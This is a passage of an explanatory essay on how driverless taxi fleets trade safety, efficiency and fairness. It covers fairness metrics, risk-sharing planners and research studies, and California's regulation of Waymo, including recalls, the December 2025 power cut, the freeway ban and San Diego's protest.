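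If the city uses this test to compare policies two at a time, it keeps Balanced, because no single rival beats it under every acceptable set of weights. Balanced beats Speed-first and Coverage-first when only safety counts, and it beats Caution-first by 61 to 58 when safety, efficiency and autonomy count equally. The city would drop Balanced under a stricter test that keeps only policies that are best under at least one acceptable set of weights. Officials who want a compromise to remain available should use the pairwise test.

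Summarising each policy by its range of possible totals would be a mistake, because the ranges for Coverage-first and its slightly improved version overlap almost completely, even though the improved version is at least as good under every set of weights. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value can't represent parity at all.

Current driving software doesn't identify hard choices. According to Wang, engineers set a planner's weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear risk. Listing the Pareto-efficient options doesn't identify hard choices either, since an option can be Pareto-efficient and still be obviously terrible.

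Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she warns that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. Wang points out that a car that handed every hard choice to a human driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous. Handing over hard choices is less of a problem for fleet policies, because a council can take weeks to decide.

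### Taboo trade-offs

Officials can get into trouble for recording a reason, especially one that mentions money. Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a value that people hold sacred, such as a human life, for an ordinary one. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive, not just difficult. In the first two of five studies in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people responded to trade-offs between money and sacred values with moral outrage and "cleansing", meaning efforts to restore their sense of their own decency.

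Outrage at trading lives for money doesn't show that the two are incomparable. Someone may be outraged because she thinks it is obvious which is worth more. Outrage also depends partly on how the trade-off is described. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with such trade-offs when they are described as routine or tragic.

Officials can avoid anger without changing a policy by describing the tradeoff differently. Suppose a slower fleet would save three pedestrians a year but cost riders $50 million in lost time. An official who opposes the change because of that cost is weighing money against lives. But if some of the riders are patients on their way to hospital, the official can say that slower cars would put patients at risk, which makes it a choice between lives and lives. That may be true without being the official's real reason. A city can make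 this harder to do by publishing the expected hours lost, injuries and refused trips before anyone puts a dollar value on them or uses them to argue for a policy.

### Hard choices as political choices

Chang writes mainly about one person choosing for herself. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies her idea to systems that affect many people. Someone torn between two careers can commit herself to one, but a developer who settles a hard choice in software commits other people to the result, and their interests and power differ. The paper concludes that such choices are political and that mathematics alone can't settle them.

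Dobbe and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty lies in vague terms such as "safe". Some researchers assume that these terms have a precise meaning and try to learn it from people's behaviour. Others hold that no scheme can capture everyone's values and defend the right to refuse a system. Still others leave the meaning to each community and measure whether outcomes are equitable. Dobbe and colleagues think each approach uses only part of the feedback that designers need. For a driverless fleet, behaviour isn't enough because people in a district that the operator excludes can't show what they want by booking rides.

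Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to have a say and a way to dissent when developers define the problem, choose what the model represents, set and test its objectives, and put it into service. If dissent persists over what the model should represent, they want developers to keep the option of not building the system.

This framework is more useful for finding neglected questions than for answering them. It includes no threshold for how much dissent should stop a project. Keeping a fleet off the road isn't neutral, because it leaves people with the buses and human drivers they already have.

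The case for a political procedure also doesn't depend on whether Chang is right about parity. If one set of weights were correct, people would still disagree about which it was. Wang argues that even if ethicists agreed on everything, they could still find several sets of weights acceptable. A city that waited for experts to discover the right weights might be waiting for something that doesn't exist, while the fleet kept running on whatever weights its engineers had chosen.

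## What fairness costs and who should receive it

So far, a single number has stood for fairness: the service rate in the worst-served district. Planners and researchers use several other measures, and a fleet can do well on one and badly on another:

- Equal service: the fleet serves the same share of requests in every district.
- Equal delay: every trip loses the same amount of time to waiting or traffic.
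- Best outcome for the worst-off: whoever ends up with least gets as much as possible.
- Equal risk: the fleet puts everyone on the road in the same danger, inside its cars or outside them.

Equal service rates can conflict with equal waiting times. Suppose the centre and the outskirts each send 100 requests an hour. Cars reach everyone in 5 minutes, except for 20 people on the outskirts who would wait 15. If the fleet accepts every request, both districts have a service rate of 100 percent, but the average wait is 5 minutes in the centre and 7 on the outskirts. If it refuses the 20 distant requests, the average waits become equal, but the service rate on the outskirts drops to 80 percent.

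Equal delay can also mean either the same number of minutes for every passenger or the same proportion of each trip. A five-minute delay lengthens a 10-minute trip by half but a 40-minute trip by only an eighth, so a fleet cannot equalise both.

Equality can conflict with helping the worst-off, too. Suppose the fleet could serve 80 percent of requests in the centre, but narrow roads limit it to 60 percent on the outskirts. Strict equality would cut the centre to 60 percent without helping anyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The worst-off standard avoids it by letting the centre have whatever the outskirts can't use. However, that standard would require taking any number of trips from the centre to add one on the outskirts, as long as the outskirts still had less.

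### The price of fairness

Airlines face a similar conflict when bad weather forces air traffic controllers to reschedule flights. Researchers have designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, but most remain unused, apparently because some airlines would lose out. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, used this example to introduce a general measure of what fairness costs:

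price of fairness = (*T* − *F*) / *T*.

Here *T* is the largest total benefit any allocation could give, and *F* is the total under the fair allocation. A price of 0.25 means that the fair allocation gives a quarter less total benefit than the maximum.

Max-min fairness and proportional fairness are two definitions of a fair allocation. Max-min fairness raises the lowest benefit as far as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Proportional fairness favours a change if the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses.

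Suppose the fleet can serve all 100 requests in the centre and 50 of the 100 on the outskirts. Trips on the outskirts are longer, so each extra one means two fewer in the centre. The largest possible total is 150 trips. Under max-min fairness, the fleet moves cars outwards until it serves about 67 requests in each district. The total falls by 11 percent, to about 133 trips.

Under proportional fairness, the cars stay where they are. Moving enough of them to raise trips on the outskirts from 50 to 51 would cut trips in the centre from 100 to 98. That is a 2 percent gain and a 2 percent loss, so there is no net gain. Fairness then doesn't reduce the total number of trips, but half the people on the outskirts still can't get a ride.

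For *n* groups, Bertsimas and colleagues proved that the price is at most

1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under proportional fairness, and

1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under max-min fairness.

| Number of groups | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest price, proportional | 9% | 25% | 44% | 64% | 81% |
| Highest price, max-min | 11% | 36% | 64% | 85% | 96% |

These are worst cases, and the actual loss can be zero. But they show why a city should draw its districts carefully. Max-min fairness among four large districts can reduce the total benefit by at most 36 percent, while among 100 small neighbourhoods it could eliminate nearly all of it. Using larger districts limits the possible loss but hides differences within each district.

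One of the two main assumptions behind the bounds is that every group would get the same maximum benefit if the fleet were run solely for that group. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) extends the exact results to groups with different maximum benefits.

The other assumption is that the city can blend its policies. Without it, the share of trips lost to fairness can approach 100 percent, even with only two groups. Suppose the city must choose one of three policies. The first gives district A 100 trips and district B none, the second does the reverse, and the third gives each district one trip. The third policy is the fair one under both definitions, and choosing it loses 98 percent of the possible trips. If the city could alternate between the first two, each district would average 50 trips and no trips would be lost. As with the rotation of fleet policies discussed earlier,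 alternating only helps people who can wait for their district's turn.

The efficiency lost by making service fairer also depends on what the city counts as a benefit. Suppose the centre sends 300 requests and the outskirts 100, and the fleet can serve either all the requests from one district or half the requests from each. Splitting the fleet reduces the number of trips from 300 to 200, a loss of one third. But if the city adds up the two districts' service rates instead, the total is 100 percent either way, and there is no loss. An operator and a district's residents could therefore report very different losses from the same change.

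If we use efficiency to stand in for total benefit in the four-policy example, moving from Speed-first to Coverage-first loses 44 percent of that benefit, as efficiency falls from 90 to 50. Most of the loss comes in the move from Speed-first to Balanced, which gains 25 points of fairness and loses 31 of efficiency. Going on to Coverage-first gains another 35 points of fairness and loses only 9 of efficiency. A city that stopped at Balanced to limit the loss of efficiency would already have taken most of that loss and would miss the larger gain in fairness.

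### Unequal delays in three cities

*Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unfair delays in simulated driverless fleets in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. The trips came from each city's taxi records and the streets from OpenStreetMap. The street networks ranged from 4,594 junctions in Manhattan to 18,702 in Chicago.

In the main test, each city had as many cars as junctions, and all the cars set out at once, which made congestion far more severe than in ordinary traffic. Even under the best method, the average trip in Chicago took 17 times as long as it would have on empty roads. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the delays themselves.

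The researchers measured each trip's slowdown by dividing its time by the time it would take on empty roads. No trip length was always slowed the most. When every car in Manhattan took its shortest route, the longest trips were slowed most, but in Chicago, two more sophisticated routing methods slowed the shortest trips most. Long trips run into more jams, while the same wait increases a short trip's time by a larger percentage.

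Trips that started in some zones were also consistently slower than trips of similar length from elsewhere, and these zones tended to be next to each other. The gaps widened as traffic grew and were larger between starting points than between destinations.

Hu and colleagues then designed a rerouting method called SPARE, which works in three steps:

1. It records how long each car has waited and where cars have been waiting recently.
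2. At regular intervals, it selects the cars with the longest total waits, up to a fixed number.
3. It gives each of these cars a new route that keeps down both the distance and the recent waiting along the way.

The study compared SPARE with six other methods. Two sent cars along short routes with little or no coordination, and a third spread traffic until no driver could save time by switching routes. PIBT and GLC coordinated which car moved first, and FAIR-RD gave priority to cars that were already late. SPARE adds rerouting to GLC, so comparing their results shows the effect of rerouting.

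| City | Travel time, GLC | Travel time, SPARE | Gap between starting zones, GLC | Gap between starting zones, SPARE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manhattan | 3.57 | 2.81 | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 4.10 | 4.03 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Chicago | 15.63 | 15.36 | 4.54 | 4.16 |

Travel time here means the fleet's total travel time divided by what it would be on empty roads. The gap between zones is the standard deviation of their slowdowns, adjusted for trip length. In Manhattan, SPARE cut travel time by 21 percent and the gap by 45 percent. In San Francisco and Chicago, it cut travel time by less than 2 percent in both cities, and the gap by 3 percent and 8 percent respectively.

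Manhattan's fleet became fairer mainly because it avoided jams. Helping the most delayed cars first made little difference, since the results barely changed when Hu and colleagues rerouted delayed cars at random instead. When they ignored recent congestion in choosing the new routes, almost the whole gain disappeared. FAIR-RD, which let late cars go first without changing their routes, had longer travel times and a wider gap than GLC. The improvement in Manhattan required about twice as much computing.

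In Chicago, PIBT left an 8 percent smaller gap between starting zones than SPARE did, but its total travel time was 7 percent longer and its gap between destinations was wider.

### Moving idle cars

A fleet can also become fairer by moving idle cars. *RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for shared rides in Manhattan. Before service begins, a language model writes rules for matching requests to cars and for moving idle cars. During service, the software sends idle cars one at a time to areas where it predicts requests. After each move, it lowers its estimate of unmet demand in that area, so the next car is more likely to go somewhere else.

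In this study, fairness means that vehicles get similar amounts of work. An optional rule multiplies each car's matching scores by e^(−*ρz*), where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the car's earnings exceed the fleet average and *ρ* is the strength of the rule. At full strength (*ρ* = 1), a car with earnings one standard deviation below average has its scores multiplied by about 2.7.

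| | Spread of distance driven | Spread of orders per car | Fleet's total reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 2,114 m | 1.84 | 9,328 |
| Fairness rule at full strength | 1,710 m | 1.75 | 9,363 |
| Moving idle cars | 957 m | 1.66 | 9,470 |
| Both | 1,119 m | 1.85 | 9,306 |

Moving idle cars spread the work more evenly than the fairness rule did, and the fleet also served slightly more requests. Zhao and colleagues explain that low-earning cars are typically idle, so moving them to busy areas gives them work. When the fleet was already moving its idle cars, adding the fairness rule at full strength made the work less even.

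This kind of fairness matters for human drivers because their incomes depend on getting enough work, but driverless cars have no income. The study didn't measure fairness between riders or districts, which moving cars could reduce. If most requests come from the centre, idle cars will leave the outskirts for it. A city that wanted to help the worst-served district would send some of them to the outskirts instead, as the regional penalties in the Manhattan pricing study did.

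### When fairness is nearly free

A fleet gives up little to become fairer when it can do so by cutting waste. In *Fair and Safe*, Shi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated an intersection where software gave priority to one car at a time, favouring those that had waited longest or fallen behind the others. They measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when all cars get equal turns and 1/*n* when one of *n* cars gets every turn. In heavy and very uneven traffic, the index was 0.98 and the intersection handled 3,480 vehicles an hour, compared with 0.93 and 1,440 when every car had to stop before crossing.

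However, the comparison was with an all-way stop, which handles heavy traffic poorly. There were no collisions under the new system, but cars came dangerously close to one another more often, so some of the gain may have come from reduced safety margins.

The food charity's new rule and the Colorado traffic controller also beat wasteful alternatives. Results like these don't show what we would have to give up for more fairness once the waste is gone.

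Fairness is likely to reduce efficiency more when the fleet has no idle cars, because sending a car to the outskirts takes it from someone in the centre who was about to use it. Longer trips add to the loss by keeping cars busy for longer. More cars would help, but someone would have to pay for them to sit idle when demand is low at noon.

### Sharing risk on the road

A car also distributes risk every time it chooses a path. If it moves closer to the oncoming lane to give a cyclist more room, it lowers the cyclist's risk and may raise its passenger's. Suppose a car has three ways to pass, with the following invented risk scores:

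| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay close to the cyclist | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Move over | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Cross the centre line | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Staying close has the lowest total risk. Moving over is best for whoever is in most danger. Crossing the centre line makes the risks equal, but it is more dangerous for both people than moving over.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, built these considerations into software. For each possible path, their planner uses a neural network to predict where other people are likely to go, and from this it calculates every road user's chance of a collision at each moment. It multiplies that chance by the harm the collision would do to get the person's risk, and uses the highest risk along the path as their score.

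The harm estimate runs from 0 to 1 and comes from American crash records. It depends mainly on how much a collision would change someone's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 36 km/h hits a 90-kilogram cyclist and bicycle moving at 18 km/h in the same direction, the cyclist's speed changes by about 17 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. The model also treats people who are not enclosed in a vehicle separately from those who are. It leaves out age, gender and property damage.

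The planner then gives each path a risk cost:

cost = *w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk between people + *w*₃ × *H*ᵞ − a discount for responsibility.

*H* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and represents concern for the worst-off. The discount gives less weight to the risk to people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. In the cyclist example, if only average risk and the difference count, with equal weights, the totals are 7 for staying close, 4.5 for moving over and 5 for crossing the line. The car moves over because that option has the lowest total.

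Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence, though. Suppose a path has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. The risk is 0.0005, but with *γ* at 1 the worst-harm term is 0.5, a thousand times as large. With *γ* at 10 the term falls to about 0.001, roughly twice the risk. Whoever sets *γ* therefore largely decides how strongly the car protects the worst-off.

There is also a maximum acceptable risk, which works like a safety floor. A car has to stay behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed it. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner ignores speed and comfort and considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the maximum or final values for the weights, because they think society should agree on both.

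They tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists were still in more danger than other people because a crash hurts them more.

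In the simulated accidents, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to errors in the risk estimates. They couldn't test the responsibility discount, because the other road users didn't react to the car. When TUM (2023) announced the work, the planner had run only in simulation, and the university planned to test it on the road in a research vehicle.

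Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from its own car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner may predict exactly where both vehicles are going, but the other driver doesn't know. Their own planner therefore also estimates how well other people can predict what the car will do.

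Researchers compared a car that minimised the average of its own and others' risk with one that minimised only its own, in 683 simulated scenarios. Minimising the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A car that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put itself in so much danger. Here too, the other vehicles didn't react, and the researchers set their drivers' uncertainty by hand.

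*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a similar risk score as a limit instead of a penalty. Its controller learns to drive as well as it can while keeping total expected risk below a threshold. During training, it adjusts a multiplier on risk, similar to the weight a floor implies. Li and Okhrin report that, in scenarios from recorded traffic, the controller reduced risk compared with other methods without driving worse.

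For a robotaxi fleet, the right balance also depends on whether anyone is in the car. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard. An empty car has no passenger to protect, so it can give a cyclist as much room as it can without endangering anyone else. Planning software designed as if every trip had a passenger would shift risk onto the cyclist without making anyone safer.

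### What the measures miss

All these measures can look good while some people fare badly. Suppose a district has 1,000 ride requests, 20 of them from wheelchair users, and no car has a ramp. The service rate can be 98 percent even though no wheelchair user gets a ride. The worst-off standard would reveal this if applied to groups of riders instead of districts.

Delay measures can discourage operators from serving disabled people. Someone who needs three extra minutes to board adds to the fleet's average delay, so an operator could improve its score by avoiding such trips. A city could leave boarding time out of the score, or start counting delay only after each rider has had the time they need to board. It would also have to check where the ride ends, since a drop-off across a busy road from the destination may be useless to a blind rider.

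A $15 fare takes up more of a poor person's budget than a rich person's, and a ten-minute delay can make an hourly worker miss part of a shift. A service rate based on requests leaves out people who don't request rides because they can't afford the fare. Comparing rich and poor districts helps, but it misses poor people who live in rich districts.

People with equal risk scores can also face unequal danger. An older pedestrian is likely to suffer more than a younger one from the same impact, but the Munich harm model treats them alike because its designers left out age and other personal characteristics, in line with ethics guidelines and the law in many countries. Slowing down wherever frail people are likely to be walking would protect them without requiring the car to estimate anyone's age. Britain's draft rule against disproportionate increases in risk to any group could support such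 a policy.

Biased records can make these problems harder to notice. Taxi records show where taxis picked people up, so a neighbourhood that drivers avoided appears to have little demand. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that historical demand may reflect such bias and that their measures don't cover demographic fairness.

An operator that plans from its fleet's own records can make the bias worse. Suppose people in the outskirts make 100 requests a day in the first year, the fleet serves 90 percent of them, and the people it refuses stop asking. If each year the operator cuts service to match the remaining demand and again serves 90 percent, requests fall to 59 a day after five years, while the service rate stays at 90 percent.

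A city has to count people who want to travel but have stopped requesting rides. It could survey residents who don't use the fleet, or compare ride requests with population and bus use. Measuring service by disability or income would require personal information that riders may not want to give an operator. In a district with few trips, even a table without names could identify someone.

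## Who has the authority to set the trade-off

A real city in California can't pick whichever policy it likes, as the city in the four-policy example can. State agencies decide whether a driverless fleet may operate there, and the operator decides most of what the fleet then does. The city therefore has little power to act on its own judgment about how to weigh safety against fairness.

California still supervises these fleets more closely than some other states do. According to Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026), those states let companies start with little oversight, while California requires approval from two agencies before a company may charge for rides.

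### How two state agencies share the work

The state legislature put the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge of driverless cars on public roads. An operator tells the DMV where, at what speeds and in what weather its cars can drive. The DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The operator needs the DMV's approval again before expanding the area where its cars drive.

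The operator then applies to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers for money. Since the DMV already judges the driving, the commission concentrates on the passengers. It reviews the operator's passenger safety plan, which explains how riders find the right car, how they reach a person during the trip and how the service works for disabled people.

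Other bodies have narrower powers. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, oversees recalls. Airports decide whether robotaxis may serve their property. San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the buses and trolleys, regulates taxis but has no authority over robotaxis.

Neither state test requires a fleet to serve every district, and neither covers the effects on bus services or taxi drivers' jobs. This arrangement works like the safety floor in the earlier example, where an operator free to pick the most efficient policy above a floor of 70 would run Balanced, no matter how much higher Coverage-first scored on fairness.

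The commission could probably go further. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) cites a state law that lets the commission do whatever is "necessary and convenient" to regulate these carriers. The gap therefore seems to come more from how the commission has used its authority than from a lack of it.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its service in answers to the commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. At about 5 p.m. requests began to come in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion, and at 5:55 Waymo suspended its service.

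Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Workers retrieved the remaining cars, 63 at most. Emergency crews moved two cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

Waiting for confirmation is a precaution when one car does it, but when hundreds of cars wait at once, they block the streets for everyone else, including people who never ride in them. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in confirmation requests and a way to signal to its cars that an area has lost power. It told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules needed to address.

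The fixes may well work, but they don't settle who should decide how many remote workers to keep on duty or how bad a jam must get before the fleet stops. At present, Waymo decides how to trade off its own cost of having more staff against the time other people would lose if it had fewer.

The number of stops is also a poor measure of their effect on a city, because every stop counts equally. A car that stops for two minutes in front of a trolley with 150 people aboard delays them by a total of five hours, while the same stop on an empty side street delays almost no one.

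San Francisco had already raised such problems in 2023, when its transport agency, SFMTA, complained that the commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents of driverless cars interfering with the city's streets, but had neither investigated them nor limited the service. The agency added that the city lacked the tools to enforce anything itself.

### What the April rules changed

The state gave regulators and emergency crews more tools the following spring. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April. According to Sierra Daily News, when public safety requires it, the DMV can now limit a fleet's size, its speed, or where and in what weather it drives. The DMV can therefore deal with one problem without stopping the whole service.

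Police can also cite the company when its car breaks a traffic law. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

Local officials can order driverless cars to clear an area, but this power is narrow. A fire chief can use it to clear a street during a fire, but a transport planner can't use it to keep cars off trolley tracks every rush hour.

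CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. The state was still phasing in some of the April rules, so the episode doesn't show that they failed. But for events with a known date and place, such as fireworks shows, a city would benefit more from the power to close streets to the fleet in advance than from an emergency order after a jam has formed.

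### A priority inside the software

A federal recall revealed a trade-off that Waymo had made in its software. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo updated in July, the company says the problem occurred because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software is better at recognising these zones, gives them a higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one.

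The old ranking resembles a rulebook that puts avoiding a hazard above staying out of a closed lane. That makes sense if the lane is empty, but if people are working there, it can protect the rider by endangering the workers. Waymo set the ranking itself, and its committees reviewed the incidents, restricted freeway driving and decided on the recall. However, the filing doesn't show how many incidents the ranking caused. If the cars mostly failed to recognise work zones, a different ranking would have made little difference.

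Waymo had already corrected a similar priority in 2025. Some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which NHTSA received that December, traces the fault to a feature meant to stop Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The problem began in August, when an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the school bus and moved it on. The corrected software prioritises staying stopped. Waymo knows of 12 police citations and no collisions from the fault.

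A regulator that approved the ranking before August would have missed this fault, because a change elsewhere in the software made the ranking dangerous. Officials would also have to test how the cars behave after major updates. A city can reasonably demand that buses be kept moving, but making this an absolute rule could recreate the same hazard.

### San Diego's protest

In January 2026 Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for a larger territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The DMV had already approved both. The expansion covered 18 counties and would more than triple Waymo's service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026).

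Two bodies protested, both from San Diego. MTS, acting on a resolution of its board, raised three concerns:

- Stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks and disrupt buses, trolleys and the transport service for disabled people. It gave the San Francisco power cut as an example.
- Robotaxis would harm the taxi trade.
- Cities and counties should have a say in whether the service comes to their communities.

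The system's taxicab advisory committee asked the commission to reject the request. It predicted that jobs and small businesses would be lost, and argued that taxis already face local oversight that their competitors avoid. Waymo replied that neither body had found anything missing from its application, and that the commission had already refused to give cities a veto because that would create rules that vary from city to city.

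Staff approved the plan on 14 August. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they explain that this procedure lets them check only whether a request complies with existing commission orders. Protesters can point to a breach of the law or a serious error in the application, but they can't object to the policy behind those orders. Staff concluded that San Diego was trying to reopen the commission's basic decision on paid driverless service. They referred questions of safe driving to the DMV, and questions of taxi competition and local control to the commission's open rulemaking, where it writes general rules.

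Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. If staff could overturn the commission's policy whenever an operator expanded, no operator or city could rely on the rules. But the commission settled the main policy in 2020, before it could see how a large fleet would affect a city. It didn't authorise Waymo's paid driverless service until August 2023, and its staff have treated each later expansion as a technical matter. In 2023, the commission itself dismissed similar objections as policy questions that didn't belong in this procedure.

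An objection based on an existing rule fared better than San Diego's call for a new one. In May, staff asked Waymo how it enforced California's ban on children riding alone. According to Infobae, the question stemmed from a formal complaint by a union of ride-hailing drivers. The union probably shared the taxi committee's interest in limiting robotaxis, but it could point to a rule that Waymo might be breaking.

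Staff also asked how Waymo would protect riders during disruptions such as the power cut. Waymo's answer covered public safety too, but the review was about Waymo's own passengers, a group that doesn't include people on a trolley stuck behind one of its cars.

### The freeway ban

The DMV can act quickly on a hazard, as it did in November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, though the order wasn't made public until the 17th.

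The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones after Waymo's earlier fixes. It will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, a driverless safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who considered this response firmer than regulators' earlier ones.

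Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injury. It also says its cars have about 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury. An agency that looked only at average harm might have left the cars on the freeway. The DMV instead protected one group, construction workers, who would gain nothing from a faster robotaxi ride.

The DMV's ban applied only in California, but it led Waymo to take its driverless cars off freeways in other states too. Within California, its service continued on city streets. Waymo has more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. If former freeway trips now use local roads, residents there bear some of the burden of making construction workers safer. That may be a good trade-off, but their cities had no formal role in setting it.

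### Where San Diego can take its objections

In August 2025, the commission opened the rulemaking that its staff had recommended. CPUC (2025) said the rulemaking would cover subjects such as airports, shared rides, privately owned driverless cars and children travelling alone. It didn't mention local control, though the list isn't exhaustive.

The first major decision passed five to nil on 3 December 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that the decision allows airport service under all of the commission's driverless programmes if the airport agrees. Operators must also disclose more about where and when their cars can drive.

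According to Commissioner Matthew Baker's September draft, Los Angeles, Santa Monica and San Francisco wanted operators to publish changes to their operating areas. Los Angeles also wanted operators to attest again to 30 days of experience before making certain changes, such as moving onto freeways. A union wanted local agencies to approve the return of a suspended fleet. In the draft, Baker accepted wider disclosure, rejected the new attestation and gave local agencies no power of approval.

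Los Angeles was right that freeways pose different problems, but its proposal might not have prevented the November incidents, because Waymo had begun freeway service in California a year earlier and already had far more than 30 days' experience. Restrictions that tighten when incidents recur better address incidents in an experienced fleet.

The draft didn't address San Diego's concerns about taxi jobs and city consent. The rulemaking remains open, so the commission could still take them up, but it will hear mainly from organisations with lawyers. Only three members of the public had commented on the issues in the draft, all asking for transparency. Families in Boston protested once they saw their new school times, but few people notice a rulemaking on operating permits, even if it eventually affects their street.

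San Diego could also turn to the legislature, which can give cities powers that the commission has withheld. The April rules partly carry out one of the legislature's laws, Assembly Bill 1777. CalMatters has a transcript of a hearing at which legislators planned to question the industry, police and fire departments, the DMV and the commission. The courts look less promising, because the commission's 2023 approval of Waymo survived a legal challenge.

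### Why an airport can refuse and a city can't

Driverless cars still need an airport's consent to use its site, and San Diego wants the same power. Waymo supports the airports' power, and told the commission that airport authorities are best placed to decide how driverless cars use their sites. San Diego could make the same argument about its trolley crossings.

An airport's refusal affects only trips to and from one site, but a city's refusal would also affect people who live elsewhere. Suppose a region has ten cities of equal size, and trips are equally likely to start and end in any of them. If two cities refuse the fleet, it can't make 36 percent of the trips, because they start or end in one of those two cities. Most taxi trips are short and stay within one city, so the real loss would be smaller, but cars might also have to drive around the two cities.

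Airports can also bargain with operators, who need their consent. IT之家's *加州全票通过决议* (2026) notes that operators must negotiate separately with each new airport over safety, congestion, emergencies and use of the kerb. Koopman thinks airport trips are a large part of robotaxis' potential revenue. A city that owns its airport may therefore have more influence over the fleet at the terminal than on its own streets.

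### The case for deciding at state level

A statewide rule lets a rider cross a city boundary without changing cars, and it lets one expert agency judge evidence that few towns could assess. A small council can't easily tell whether a software update has fixed a fault in construction zones. It would also miss a pattern if one incident happened on its own streets and another in a neighbouring town.

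State control can also protect minorities from local majorities. The 29 organisations and individuals that supported Waymo's expansion in their first responses included disability groups such as the National Federation of the Blind of California and LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired. Driverless cars may give blind people freedom that a bus timetable doesn't. If a city council refused the fleet to protect taxi drivers, blind residents would lose that option however safe the cars were.

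This support doesn't show that the service works for every disabled person, since a wheelchair user may need a ramp that a blind rider doesn't. It also had no formal weight. Staff approved the plan because it was complete, and they set aside San Diego's objections because those concerned policy. The procedure did not involve weighing the benefits to blind riders against the costs to taxi drivers.

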